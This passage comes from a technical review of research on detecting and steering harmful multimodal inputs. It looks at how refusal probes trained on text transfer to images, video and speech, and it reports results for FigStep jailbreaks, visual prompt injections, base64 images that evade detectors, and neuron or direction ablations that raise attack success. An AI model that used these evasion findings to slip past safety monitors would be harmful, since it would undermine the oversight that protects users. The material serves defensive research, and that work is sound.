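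Neither image test included harmless requests in the same visual format as the jailbreaks, such as "Steps to bake bread" above an empty numbered list. A detector that reacted to the layout of FigStep images would distinguish them well from MM-Vet images, but it would also block harmless requests with that layout.

All three models are also old. In the comparisons of typed and drawn questions, current models read drawn text much better, so the gap could be smaller on them.

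### Choosing a layer for images

Jiang and colleagues also tracked which layers the refusal signal appeared in. They compared direct harmful questions with jailbreak versions, each with and without a generated picture. Direct questions gave a strong signal across the layers, even with a picture. Jailbreaks gave a weaker signal that peaked closer to the last layer, and latest when they included a picture. Attacks with later peaks tended to succeed more often, but the paper shows this in a plot without a correlation coefficient.

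Direct questions with pictures kept a strong signal, so the indirect wording seems to matter more than the presence of an image. The curves also follow a list partly made up of refusal words, so they might show the model moving towards a refusal late without showing when it represented the harm.

Still, a layer chosen on typed prompts could be too early for images. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the choice of layers mattered much more for images than for text. When they averaged over all layers instead of using the selected ones, AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.861 on typed FigStep and from 0.830 to 0.640 on the images. With the selected layers removed, AUROC on the images was 0.502, about chance.

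SALLIE's results support the same conclusion. At each layer, this detector finds the labelled examples most similar to the new input and computes the share that are malicious, then averages these shares over a range of layers. Azov and colleagues used validation data to search for the best range, separately for typed and visual inputs. On Gemma-3-4B they chose layers 0 to 16 for text and 17 to 33 for images. On Phi-3.5-vision the ranges were 0 to 15 and 8 to 15, and on SmolVLM2 they were 12 to 23 and 18 to 23. The image range started later than the text range in all three models. The search covered only seven preset ranges, so the exact boundaries mean little.

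OmniGuard instead chooses the layer at which matching inputs in two modalities are most alike. Let $e_i$ be the hidden state of a caption and $l_i$ that of its picture, each averaged over all tokens. The U-Score compares the similarity of matching pairs with that of mismatched ones:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \cos(e_i, l_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, l_j).$$

Verma and colleagues computed the score for Molmo-7B using the 517 examples in MM-Vet v2, with captions that Molmo generated. The score was highest at layer 22 of 28. For speech, they used LLaMA-Omni 8B with 636 recordings and their transcripts, and chose layer 21 of 32.

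A high U-Score doesn't mean that the modality gap is small. To see why, suppose that all the text vectors have the same length and all the image vectors have the same length, so that cosine similarity is proportional to the dot product. Write $e_i = a + x_i$ and $l_i = b + y_i$, where $a$ and $b$ are the averages for text and images. The term $a \cdot b$ appears in both halves of the formula and cancels, which leaves

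$$U \propto \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i x_i \cdot y_i .$$

The offset between the two averages affects the U-Score only through the lengths. A layer can therefore have the highest U-Score and still shift every image across a text-trained probe's threshold. The sum also covers all directions and comes from ordinary pictures, so text and image representations could match for subjects such as fruit and furniture but differ along the harmfulness direction.

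Verma and colleagues trained new classifiers for images and speech. They could have tested their premise directly by training a classifier on typed prompts at layer 22 of Molmo and applying it to images. They did run this kind of test across languages, where a classifier trained on 37 natural and cipher languages was 81.9% accurate on the languages it had not seen.

### Retraining on images

OmniGuard's image classifier has two hidden layers and takes Molmo's averaged hidden state as input. Its harmful training examples were 2,000 image-query pairs from JailBreakV-28K, a benchmark of multimodal jailbreaks, and 1,024 from VLSafe, whose typed queries are themselves harmful. Its harmless examples were the 517 pairs from MM-Vet v2.

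The table shows the share of inputs each detector classified correctly. Verma and colleagues trained VLMGuard, a separate detector, on the same examples. It is unrelated to the VLM-GUARD defence. Llama Guard 3 Vision was trained separately. SafeBench here refers to a benchmark of 2,300 examples, not FigStep's question set of the same name.

| Test set | OmniGuard | VLMGuard | Llama Guard 3 Vision |
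|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 100.0% | 99.8% | 47.4% |
| HADES | 100.0% | 98.0% | 76.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 99.8% | 92.2% | 31.9% |
| VLSBench | 92.2% | 74.5% | 4.0% |
| SafeBench | 91.6% | 73.9% | 68.4% |
| RTVLM | 89.0% | 94.0% | 56.5% |
| Average | 95.4% | 88.7% | 47.4% |

Verma and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but they describe no harmless inputs in the image tests, so the figures are probably recall (the true-positive rate). Another detector in their comparison, LlavaGuard, scored only 3.4% on FigStep and 12.1% on SafeBench. Such low scores would be unlikely if many of the inputs were harmless, because a detector that rarely flags anything gets harmless inputs right.

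A detector that flagged every input would score 100% on all six test sets, so OmniGuard's false-alarm rate on images is unknown. It may be high, because nearly six in seven of OmniGuard's training examples were harmful, which pushes a classifier towards flagging inputs it is unsure about.

A second group of tests presented harmful requests as altered text inside an image. OmniGuard caught all the rotated and mirrored requests and at least 98.8% of those in two other altered forms, but only 0.4% of requests written in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It therefore doesn't flag every image of text. It probably missed the base64 requests because Molmo's hidden states reflect the meaning of mirrored words but not of base64, although the typed instructions accompanying the images may also differ between versions.

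Much of OmniGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3 Vision may come from its training data, because VLMGuard did nearly as well with the same examples. JailBreakV-28K could contain images or templates similar to those in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, and Verma and colleagues report no check for overlap. OmniGuard's 92.2% on VLSBench is more impressive, although a detector that flagged every picture of drugs or weapons would also score well there.

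SALLIE's test did include harmless images, with 460 inputs from visual question-answering sets alongside 646 visual attacks. The attacks were 200 FigStep images and 446 visual prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an image to override those of the application. With its best settings on Phi-3.5, SALLIE reached an F1 of 0.99 on visual inputs with no false alarms. This is good evidence that the hidden states separate these attacks from ordinary questions about pictures.

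The image results are weaker evidence that the detectors separate attacks from harmless inputs by harm. Some of the advantage on images could come from appearance, since FigStep images and screenshots with planted instructions look very different from most question-answering pictures. On typed inputs, where attacks and harmless prompts look more alike, the same model's F1 was only 0.73 to 0.79. Azov and colleagues also plotted the hidden states and found that visual attacks formed fairly compact groups, while typed attacks overlapped more with harmless text.

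Results also varied by source, so a single average for image attacks can hide a complete failure on one kind of image. On Gemma-3, SALLIE missed 1% of the injections from one benchmark and all 140 from another, Astra. Azov and colleagues had rendered the Astra injections as images of text, in a layout absent from the training data. On Phi-3.5, SALLIE caught all 140.

### Spoken requests

For audio, Verma and colleagues used the English part of their text training set, which consists of 2,800 examples from the Aegis safety dataset, half of them harmful. They converted these examples to speech with Kokoro and trained a new classifier on LLaMA-Omni's hidden states for the recordings. This detector was therefore also retrained, on audio, even though its examples started as text.

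The detector averaged 93.1% over nine spoken test sets. It scored 91.1% on AIAH, a collection of 350 spoken questions made by other researchers, and about 94% on two spoken versions of SafeBench. Verma and colleagues made the other six sets with Kokoro, a speech synthesizer that also produced speech the detector was trained on. The table compares the detector's results on these six sets with those of their English text classifier.

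| Test set | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 98.9% | 90.0% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| HarmBench | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| SALAD-Bench | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| Forbidden Questions | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| Jigsaw toxicity | 82.0% | 93.2% |

Only the Jigsaw figure seems to reflect false alarms. In the multilingual text tests, one baseline flagged about 0.1% or less of the inputs in each of the first five sets, yet it was 48.6% accurate on Jigsaw. A detector that flags almost nothing would reach that accuracy only if about half of the inputs were harmless.

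The spoken detector did better than the typed one on four of the five sets that appear to be entirely harmful, but 11 points worse on Jigsaw, a set of online comments that is half toxic and half harmless. A detector that flags more inputs, harmful or harmless, would produce this pattern. If it caught 95% of the toxic comments in Jigsaw, an accuracy of 82% would mean that it also flagged about 31% of the harmless ones. This is only a rough guide, because a detector of harmful requests may make different mistakes on online comments.

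The comparison can't isolate the effect of speech either, because the classifier for typed requests reads a 70-billion-parameter text model and the one for spoken requests reads an 8-billion-parameter audio model. To separate the effect of speech from that of the model, the researchers would have had to run both versions of each request through LLaMA-Omni. They could then also have tested the typed-request classifier on the recordings.

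### Thresholds on new inputs

SALLIE is the clearest example of a detector that ranks images well but has the wrong threshold. Azov and colleagues first chose one set of image settings for both Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, including a threshold of 0.90. They then changed only the threshold, choosing a new one for each model to minimize misses with at most 0.1% false positives on validation data.

On Phi-3.5, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.68 raised the F1 on visual inputs from 0.50 to 0.99. There were no false alarms at the lower threshold, so there can't have been any at the higher one. Without false alarms, F1 depends only on the share $q$ of attacks that the detector catches:

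$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

An F1 of 0.50 therefore means that the detector caught a third of the attacks, and 0.99 means that it caught about 98%. Even before the threshold changed, the scores separated attacks from harmless images nearly perfectly. The same change of threshold raised the F1 from 0.68 to 0.98 on Gemma-4-E2B, a model that Azov and colleagues had not used to choose the other settings. It made no difference on Gemma-3 and slightly lowered the result on SmolVLM2.

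The threshold that worked badly in this experiment came from images on two models, not from text. The separate thresholds for text and image inputs were 0.61 and 0.90 on Gemma-3, and 0.69 and 0.68 on Phi-3.5. The two Phi-3.5 values are close, but that doesn't mean one threshold would work for both kinds of input, because the text and image versions of the detector use different layers and different numbers of neighbours.

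A threshold that keeps false positives low on one set of images may not do so on another. When Azov and colleagues tuned all of SALLIE's settings on Phi-3.5, again with a limit of 0.1% false positives on validation data, the detector flagged 11% of the harmless images in the final test. A similar detector, RCS-KCD, flagged 9% on Phi-3.5 and 34% on Gemma-3 under the same rule. Thresholds set on typed prompts are unlikely to do better on images.

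Azov and colleagues also tested HiddenDetect with this strict limit, using separate thresholds for typed and visual inputs. It missed 17% of typed jailbreaks, but 91% of the visual injections and all 200 FigStep images. Under the bell-curve assumption, the original AUROC of 0.846 also corresponds to catching only about 5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Differences in how the two teams set up the detector could account for the remaining difference between the two results.

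SafeProbing comes closest to a test of a text threshold on images. While the model is writing its answer, the method pauses at a sample of positions, adds the words "Note that this is", and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". If those last words consist of $K$ tokens $d_1, \dots, d_K$, and $z$ is everything up to that point, including the added words, the score is the average loss

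$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(d_k \mid z, d_1, \dots, d_{k-1}).$$

A low loss means that the model assigns the warning a high probability. Zhao and colleagues chose a threshold of 2.0 after comparing harmful and harmless replies from a text model, Qwen2.5-7B. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to an average probability of about 14% for each token of the warning. SafeProbing stops the answer if the loss falls below the threshold at any position it checks.

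They then measured the loss on three vision-language models without fine-tuning them for the task. The table gives the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | HADES | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.17–1.96 | 1.18–2.51 | 1.08–2.53 | 3.30–4.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.26–3.75 | 0.12–1.96 | 0.17–2.65 | 3.91–5.61 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0.32–4.30 | 0.17–1.75 | 0.22–2.98 | 4.91–7.00 |

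The paper doesn't report error rates at the text threshold of 2.0, but the percentiles put bounds on them. The threshold would catch at least 90% of attacks in three of the nine attack-model pairs (FigStep on LLaVA, and MM-SafetyBench on the other two models) and miss more than 10% in each of the other six. On all three models, at least 90% of benign cases lie well above the threshold. Raising it to 3.0 would catch more attacks and probably still cause few false alarms.

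The high losses for FigStep on Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4V may not all be misses, because some replies might have been harmless. It is also unclear whether the benign cases included images. If they didn't, they are weaker evidence about false alarms on images.

These results are encouraging for SafeProbing but provide little evidence about harmfulness probes on prompts. SafeProbing checks the text the model generates, after the model has already turned the image's content into words. This avoids much of the modality problem but lets the model start a harmful answer. SafeProbing could be a useful second check where a prompt probe is unreliable on images.

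### Probes built for deployment

A probe in a real product has to work at a very low false-positive rate and on conversations of any length. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, design probes for this setting in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They describe an earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers++, as using probes across several layers efficiently enough for production. Their main experiments use text exchanges, many of them about chemical and biological weapons, so the results may not hold for images or audio.

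The probes trained by He and colleagues score every token as the conversation proceeds and average the scores over a window of the last 16 tokens. The usual training method lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the result, which causes false alarms when, for example, a harmless conversation between biologists contains alarming words. This method instead trains the probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring windows, so one alarming word is not enough to flag a conversation. The strong existing probes used for comparison already had an AUROC of 0.974, so AUROC could rise by at most 0.026, but the true-positive rate at 1% false positives rose by 35.55%. Most of the image benchmarks report AUROC or recall, so they would barely have shown this gain.

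Images could make the problem of isolated cues worse. One object can cover dozens of image tokens, so a picture of a syringe could produce high scores in several windows even when the question is about vaccination. Requiring agreement between windows might then prevent fewer false alarms than it does for text.

He and colleagues also tested probes on ciphers. They fine-tuned models to communicate in new character-level codes, then applied probes developed on the original models without retraining the probes. The AUROC was about 0.99, whereas OmniGuard missed nearly all the base64 images. The most plausible explanation for the difference is that the fine-tuned models could read their ciphers, while Molmo probably couldn't decode base64 from a picture. If so, text-trained probes are most likely to work on models that read words in images or recognise speech well. But the ciphers still reached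 the backbone as ordinary text tokens, so the result doesn't cover the changes that an image or audio encoder introduces.

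## Steering experiments with text-derived directions on images and video

In a steering experiment, researchers add a direction to a model's hidden states while it processes an input, then check whether its answers change. If adding a refusal direction derived from text prompts makes the model refuse a question about a picture, that direction affects its later layers even with an image in the context. A detection score can't show this, because hidden states can differ along a direction that has no effect on later layers.

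*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a steering experiment in a model's vision layers. In layers 7 to 10, adding a large multiple of one direction cut the refusal rate from 84% to 6%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 96%. In layers 18 to 20, the same treatment left the rate near 84%, although the representations separated clearly along that direction. *Compositional Unalignment* cites a related result in which difference-of-means directions performed better than other methods at detection but worse at steering.

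A direction can also steer a model even if it would fail to detect unsafe inputs. If researchers add enough of a refusal direction to every input, the model will refuse holiday photos as well as pictures of weapons. A probe is useful only if unsafe inputs score higher than safe ones without steering. Steering experiments therefore provide better evidence about probes when they include safe inputs, or when the amount of steering depends on each input's score.

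### A refusal direction from text, applied to images

MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), which D'Incà and colleagues published in June 2026, meets both conditions. Its direction comes entirely from typed prompts: 100 harmful instructions from a set called MaliciousInstruct and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca. The difference between the mean final-token states of the refused harmful instructions and the accepted ordinary ones, scaled to length one, gives a refusal direction $d$ for each layer. In their first experiment, they changed each hidden state $h$ to

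$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this doubles the component of $h$ along $d$. It moves inputs with a positive score towards refusal and those with a negative score towards acceptance.

The researchers asked Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B to caption images from ViSU, which has 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images, and steered them at one layer at a time. At most layers, the models refused more unsafe images than safe ones. Refusal of unsafe images peaked at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL, layer 19 in InternVL 3.5 and layer 31 in Gemma3. But steering Gemma3 at layer 10 made it also refuse 96.4% of the safe images.

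D'Incà and colleagues conclude that refusal directions from text transfer to images, but their layer-by-layer results support this less strongly than they suggest. Without steering, Qwen3-VL already refused 14.2% of the unsafe images and 0.1% of the safe ones, so the unsafe images probably started closer to refusal. If so, steering every image equally would still make the model refuse more of the unsafe ones. Adding the same amount of $d$ to every image would have shown how much of the difference in refusals came from the text-derived score.

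Stronger steering made Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refuse more unsafe images, but also more safe ones. But Gemma3's refusal rate on unsafe images was already falling at a strength of $\alpha = 2$. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with pictures, also fell as the strength increased.

### Why safe images score as refusals

To explain the false refusals, D'Incà and colleagues plotted the final-token states of 100 safe and 100 unsafe images in Gemma3. Both groups lay well towards the refusal side of the text direction. Yet unsteered Gemma3 refused only 0.1% of the safe ViSU images, so a high score on this direction did not mean the model was about to refuse. The researchers attribute the high scores to a component that all images add to the final-token state and that points partly towards refusal.

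They measured how well the direction distinguishes unsafe images from safe ones using a separation score, the difference between the two groups' average cosine similarities with $d$:

$$\mathrm{Sep} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{h \in U}\cos(h, d) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h \in S}\cos(h, d).$$

Here $U$ contains the hidden states of unsafe images and $S$ those of safe ones. The score was low in all three models and close to zero in Gemma3.

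Their correction, re-centring, subtracts the average final-token state of randomly coloured images, $\mu$, from the state of every real image. In the Gemma3 plot, this moved unsafe images towards the refused prompts and safe images towards the accepted prompts. The separation score rose in all three models.

Part of that rise could come from the formula. Suppose a safe image has a projection of 10 onto $d$, an unsafe one has a projection of 12, and both states have length 100. Their cosine similarities with $d$ are 0.10 and 0.12, so the separation score is 0.02. If re-centring subtracts 10 from both projections and reduces both lengths to 20, the similarities become 0 and 0.10, and the score rises to 0.10. The projections still differ by 2, so a probe using plain projection wouldn't necessarily detect unsafe images any better at its best threshold.

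### The gate, the step and the layer

MARS uses the re-centred score to decide which inputs to steer. It computes

$$p = d \cdot (h - \mu), \qquad s = \max(0, p)\,d,$$

so an input with a negative score gets no steering. The original rule would have pushed such an input further towards acceptance. For the rest, the strength depends on the distance $r$ from the re-centred state to the nearer of two text averages, one for accepted prompts and one for refused prompts:

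$$\alpha = \frac{r}{\lVert s \rVert + \epsilon}, \qquad \bar h = h + \alpha s .$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. D'Incà and colleagues call the region within distance $r$ a trust region, because a longer step might move the state to a point that ordinary inputs never reach. They apply the step at every prompt position and at the first generated token, since the first token largely determines whether the model refuses.

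To choose a layer, MARS uses a second set of typed prompts, 100 from HarmBench and 100 from Alpaca. It scores each layer on how similar the directions from the two sets are, how accurately the averages from the first set classify the second, and how far safe prompts lie on the safe side. It rescales the three scores, adds them and takes the layer with the highest total. This gave layer 23 of 36 in Qwen3-VL, layer 25 in InternVL 3.5 and layer 26 in Gemma3.

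The choice of layer matters a good deal. Removing the classification score from the total changed the layer selected for Molmo2 8B, and the model's refusal rate for unsafe images fell from 68.1% to 12.3%. With steering at every layer, the rate was 0.6%. HiddenDetect and SALLIE needed labelled images to find the later layers that worked best for visual inputs, but MARS found usable layers with typed prompts and coloured images. A developer of a text-trained probe could use a similar procedure.

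### Safety, utility and video

The table shows results before and after MARS on five models. The first four result columns give refusal rates. HADES, as used here, has 4,500 harmful image-text pairs, and Video-SafetyBench has 2,264 pairs of unsafe videos and harmless-looking questions. Neither contains safe inputs. MMMU measures accuracy on exam questions with pictures.

| Model | Unsafe images (ViSU) | Safe images (ViSU) | HADES | Unsafe videos | MMMU accuracy |
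|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 17.9% → 59.2% | – | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 17.2% → 95.8% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 16.7% → 88.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 62.0% → 98.3% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 65.3% → 99.5% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

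The paper's appendix gives slightly lower figures for Molmo2, 92.0% on HADES and 67.8% on videos.

On ViSU, MARS greatly increased refusal of unsafe images and increased refusal of safe ones much less. AdaSteer, an earlier steering method developed for text models, hardly changed the results on the same images. On Qwen3-VL, for example, it raised refusal of unsafe images only from 14.2% to 18.6%. MARS worked to some extent even on LLaVA-1.5-13B, where it raised refusal of unsafe images by 28.1 percentage points. That model refused so few harmful typed prompts that the direction came from only 33 of them.

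The HADES results are harder to interpret. D'Incà and colleagues replaced the harmful typed requests with a neutral instruction to explain the activity in the image, which lowered Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 94.7% to 62.0% and Molmo2's from 89.4% to 17.2%. MARS raised both rates above their original levels, so a direction derived from text can restore refusal when the harm is no longer in the typed request. But some of the images also contain written cues, so the models may have been reading the harm as text.

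The paper's introduction highlights a gain of 59.4 percentage points on video jailbreaks for Qwen3-VL, whose refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%. This gain doesn't measure detection accuracy, because the test had no harmless videos and a model that refused every question about a video would have scored 100%. MARS also estimated its offset from still images. If videos shift the hidden state further towards refusal than coloured images do, harmless videos could pass the gate too. The ViSU results are therefore better evidence that the direction responds to harm, even though the video gain for some models is just as large.

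MARS most clearly hurt performance on ordinary tasks in Qwen3.5. The steered model refused only 0.6% of the safe ViSU images, but its accuracy fell by 12.6 points on MMMU and 11.1 points on MMMU-Pro. Steering can evidently lower performance on some harmless inputs even when it causes few refusals on others.

### Re-centring and a probe's threshold

D'Incà and colleagues don't report how often the gate opened, but the gate is itself a text-derived classifier. When $p$ is positive, $\lVert s \rVert$ equals $p$, and the size of the score nearly cancels out of the update:

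$$\alpha s = \frac{r}{p + \epsilon}\,p\,d \approx r\,d .$$

Two inputs that are equally far from the text averages therefore get steps of about the same size, even if one scores barely above zero and the other scores far above it. The score determines only whether to steer. Re-centring amounts to moving the gate's threshold from zero to the average score of the coloured images.

An experiment that removed re-centring is therefore the most relevant evidence on whether re-centring could correct a probe's threshold. The table gives refusal rates on ViSU.

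| Model | Safe, without re-centring | Safe, with re-centring | Unsafe, without re-centring | Unsafe, with re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 4.0% | 1.3% | 26.4% | 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 99.2% | 7.3% | 97.1% | 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 63.9% | 10.3% | 72.8% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.8% | 2.2% | 97.9% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.3% | 0.6% | 66.4% | 51.1% |

Molmo2's results fit a uniform shift. Without re-centring, it refused nearly every image. With re-centring, it still refused most of the unsafe images but few of the safe ones. The text direction must therefore already have largely separated unsafe images from safe ones, but with the threshold in the wrong place. Re-centring with eight coloured images gave results close to those with 128.

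However, refusal rates measure the gate's decisions only indirectly. In Gemma3, re-centring raised refusal of unsafe images and lowered it for safe ones, which moving a threshold cannot do. Without re-centring, steering cut Gemma3's accuracy on MMMU-Pro from 26.5% to 17.2%, so it may have damaged the answers so badly that fewer contained a recognisable refusal.

The results put lower bounds on how often the gate opens. If the gate stays closed, the model runs unchanged, so the gate must have opened for any image that the model refuses only under MARS. In Qwen3-VL, it therefore opened for at least 64.3% of unsafe images and 2.1% of safe ones. In InternVL 3.5, it opened for at least 59.2% of unsafe images and 9.8% of safe ones. The true rates could be higher, because the model may still caption an image after steering. Both minimum false-positive rates would be too high for a filter limited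 to 1% false positives.

The experiment also makes the uncorrected threshold look worse than a frozen text threshold might be. Zero has no special meaning for raw hidden states, and a developer would normally put the threshold between the scores of harmful and harmless typed prompts. To carry that threshold $\tau$ over to images, the developer could calculate

$$\tau_{\text{image}} = \tau + d \cdot (m_{\text{image}} - m_{\text{text}}),$$

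where $m_{\text{image}}$ and $m_{\text{text}}$ are average states for neutral images and neutral typed prompts. A direct test would apply $\tau$ and $\tau_{\text{image}}$ to the same images and count the hits and false alarms for each.

This correction assumes that images shift the hidden state by roughly the same amount whatever they show. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, found some support for this in five models, at three layers each. For every prompt, they measured how adding a harmless image or a jailbreak image shifted the hidden state from its text-only position. The average shifts for the two kinds of image pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.99. The shift also overlapped with a text-only refusal direction in all 15 model-layer combinations, with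 an average cosine similarity of 0.35, so it would affect a threshold set on text.

But at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreak images moved the state further than harmless images did, so an offset averaged over harmless images would remove only part of the jailbreak shift. The offset also has to be measured on each model separately, because Yin and colleagues found that the shifts in LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were nearly at right angles to each other. A threshold can also fail in either direction. D'Incà and colleagues' images moved the state towards refusal, which causes false alarms, while Zou and colleagues found that successful image jailbreaks moved it towards the safe side, which causes misses.

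The audit also tested how the shift affects behaviour. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9% of 63 jailbreak prompts with images. Subtracting the average harmless-image direction at layer 16, scaled to the size of each prompt's shift, raised the refusal rate to 61.9%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 15.9%, which rules out the possibility that any large disturbance would restore refusal. D'Incà and colleagues report no such control for MARS.

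The size of this effect depends on how the researchers count refusals. Across all 15 combinations of model and layer, subtracting the shift raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 percentage points when they searched for refusal phrases, but by only 8 when a language model judged the responses. The judge also counted softer refusals, so the rate before steering was already 81–95%. The text-only refusal direction didn't give the best balance of safety and ordinary performance for any model family. Yin and colleagues applied it without MARS's gate, so that result doesn't contradict the gains from MARS, but it does suggest that a text direction needs more than a well-chosen layer to be a useful defence.

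Re-centring on plain coloured images did not restore Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, which was 35.6% without steering, 25.8% with MARS but no re-centring, and 24.5% with both. This is plausibly because exam questions, with their diagrams and long typed text, score higher on the refusal direction than a plain coloured image does. Re-centring would probably correct much of the error that a threshold set on text makes on simple pictures in models such as Molmo2, but a developer would still need to check the false-alarm rate on the kinds of harmless images that users send.

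### Toxicity neurons from text

MARS relies on one direction per layer. Other interventions change individual neurons, the units inside each layer's MLP, and one of them provides a more discouraging test of transfer from text. Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, built on AurA, a method for making text models less toxic. AurA records each neuron's highest activation on every toxic and non-toxic example, and calculates how well that number separates the two groups as an AUROC $a$. It then multiplies the activation of each neuron that separates them better than chance by

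$$\lambda = 2(1 - a), \qquad a > 0.5 .$$

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its activation, and one that detects toxicity perfectly keeps none. SGM uses the same formula but calculates the AUROCs from image-text examples.

Wang and colleagues applied both versions to LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested them on the same 313 examples from MM-SafetyBench. For the AurA version, they selected the neurons and set the multipliers using text alone.

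| | AurA, from text | SGM, from image-text pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 6% | 6% |
| Answers under 50 tokens | 161 of 313 | 3 of 313 |
| Median answer length | 23 tokens | 88 tokens |
| Share of original MM-Vet score retained | 78.7% | 92.9% |

The two interventions reduced harm equally, but the text-derived one shortened about half of the answers to under 50 tokens and did more damage to general vision-language ability. Very short answers have less room for harmful content, so AurA's low harm rate may partly reflect their length. Some of the short answers could also have been refusals, which Wang and colleagues don't count separately in this comparison. They found that the text-derived intervention made the model more likely to stop at the first token, but the average probability of stopping there was still below 0.1%, so most of the shortening must have happened later in the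 answer.

The damage probably occurs because some neurons associated with toxic text also help the model describe ordinary pictures. AurA weakens these neurons on every input, whereas MARS does not change inputs whose re-centred score is negative. The goals also differ, since SGM's test prompts ask for profane or abusive descriptions of images. A neuron linked to toxic wording may not respond to a polite request for dangerous instructions. The experiment is good evidence that an intervention calibrated on text can have side effects on image inputs, but it is little evidence of whether a text-trained harmfulness probe would detect harmful image inputs.

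### Neurons shared by text, images and audio

If a model uses the same neurons to handle harmful requests in every modality, a text-trained probe has a better chance of working on images and speech. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, looked for such neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, VITA-1.5 and MiniCPM-o-2.6. They scored neuron $i$ in layer $l$ by its average activation on a dataset and the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

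$$I_i^l = \big\lVert \overline{\mathrm{Act}}_i^{\,l}\, W_{\text{down}}^l[:, i] \big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $W_{\text{down}}^l[:, i]$ is the column of weights through which the neuron affects the output. They kept the top 3% of neurons in each layer for harmful inputs and removed any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary inputs. They did this separately for text, text with images and text with audio, and then kept only the neurons found in all three:

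$$N_{\text{shared}} = N_{\text{text}} \cap N_{\text{image}} \cap N_{\text{audio}} .$$

Silencing the shared neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni raised the average attack success rate on Omni-SafetyBench from 29.1% to 45.2%, compared with 30.4% when the same number of random neurons were silenced. In VITA-1.5, the rate rose from 27.7% to 46.5%, compared with 28.3% for random neurons. Accuracy on OmniBench, a test of general multimodal ability, stayed about the same in both models. Together with the random controls, this is fairly convincing evidence that the shared neurons matter for refusal in particular.

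The overlap itself is weaker evidence that the model represents harm the same way across modalities. When searching for the neurons, Yu and colleagues added a typed warning to every harmful input, but not to ordinary inputs, stating that the request was unsafe and that the model should refuse it. Neurons that respond to this warning would appear in all three sets even if the model processed harmful images and harmful speech differently. The researchers explain that the warning activates safety behaviour that jailbreaks would otherwise suppress. However, the search could then find neurons that help carry out a refusal once the danger is stated in text, whereas a harmfulness probe has to work without such a warning.

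In the strengthening experiment, Yu and colleagues tripled the activations of the shared neurons and did not use the warning at test time. This lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni from 51.2% to 12.2% for text with images, and from 23.2% to 8.0% for text with audio. The refusal rate on harmless typed prompts that sound dangerous hardly changed, rising from 41.3% to 42.0%. The study didn't measure false refusals on harmless images or recordings.

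Strengthening the same neurons also lowered attack success on video, although Yu and colleagues had used no video to find them. On Video-SafetyBench, attack success fell from 30.6% to 13.9% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 33.7% to 22.7% in VITA-1.5. The effect transferred to a new kind of input, but the neurons came from images and audio as well as text, and video has much more in common with still images than with typed prompts. Strengthening $N_{\text{text}}$ alone and measuring refusal of harmful and harmless images would be more comparable to using a text-trained probe. Yu and colleagues silenced the text neurons separately, which raised attack success in VITA-1.5 from 10.0% to 58.4%, but they only tested this on typed requests.

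## Ablation and steering experiments on spoken requests

An audio language model's refusal of a harmful spoken request could depend on a signal from the audio encoder and projector, or on the language backbone inherited from a text model. A text-trained probe is more likely to work in the second case, because it already reads that backbone. To test which one refusal depends on, Foo and Lee removed directions from five audio language models, one place at a time, and measured how much less each model tended to refuse.

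### Removing directions from the projector and the backbone

Their 588 pairs of recordings match each harmful request with a harmless prompt on the same subject. For example, a request for malware is paired with a sentence about how incident responders contain malware. At each backbone layer, they computed a unit-length difference-of-means direction $r$ from the final-position states. The projector's output has no comparable final position, so they averaged each clip's audio vectors before taking the difference.

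They then ablated $r$ from the activations and rescaled them to their original length. They did this at every position but in only one layer per run, to see which layers matter. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, had removed a single direction from every layer at once.

The outcome measure is the refusal margin, which uses the model's scores $z_t$ for the first token of its answer:

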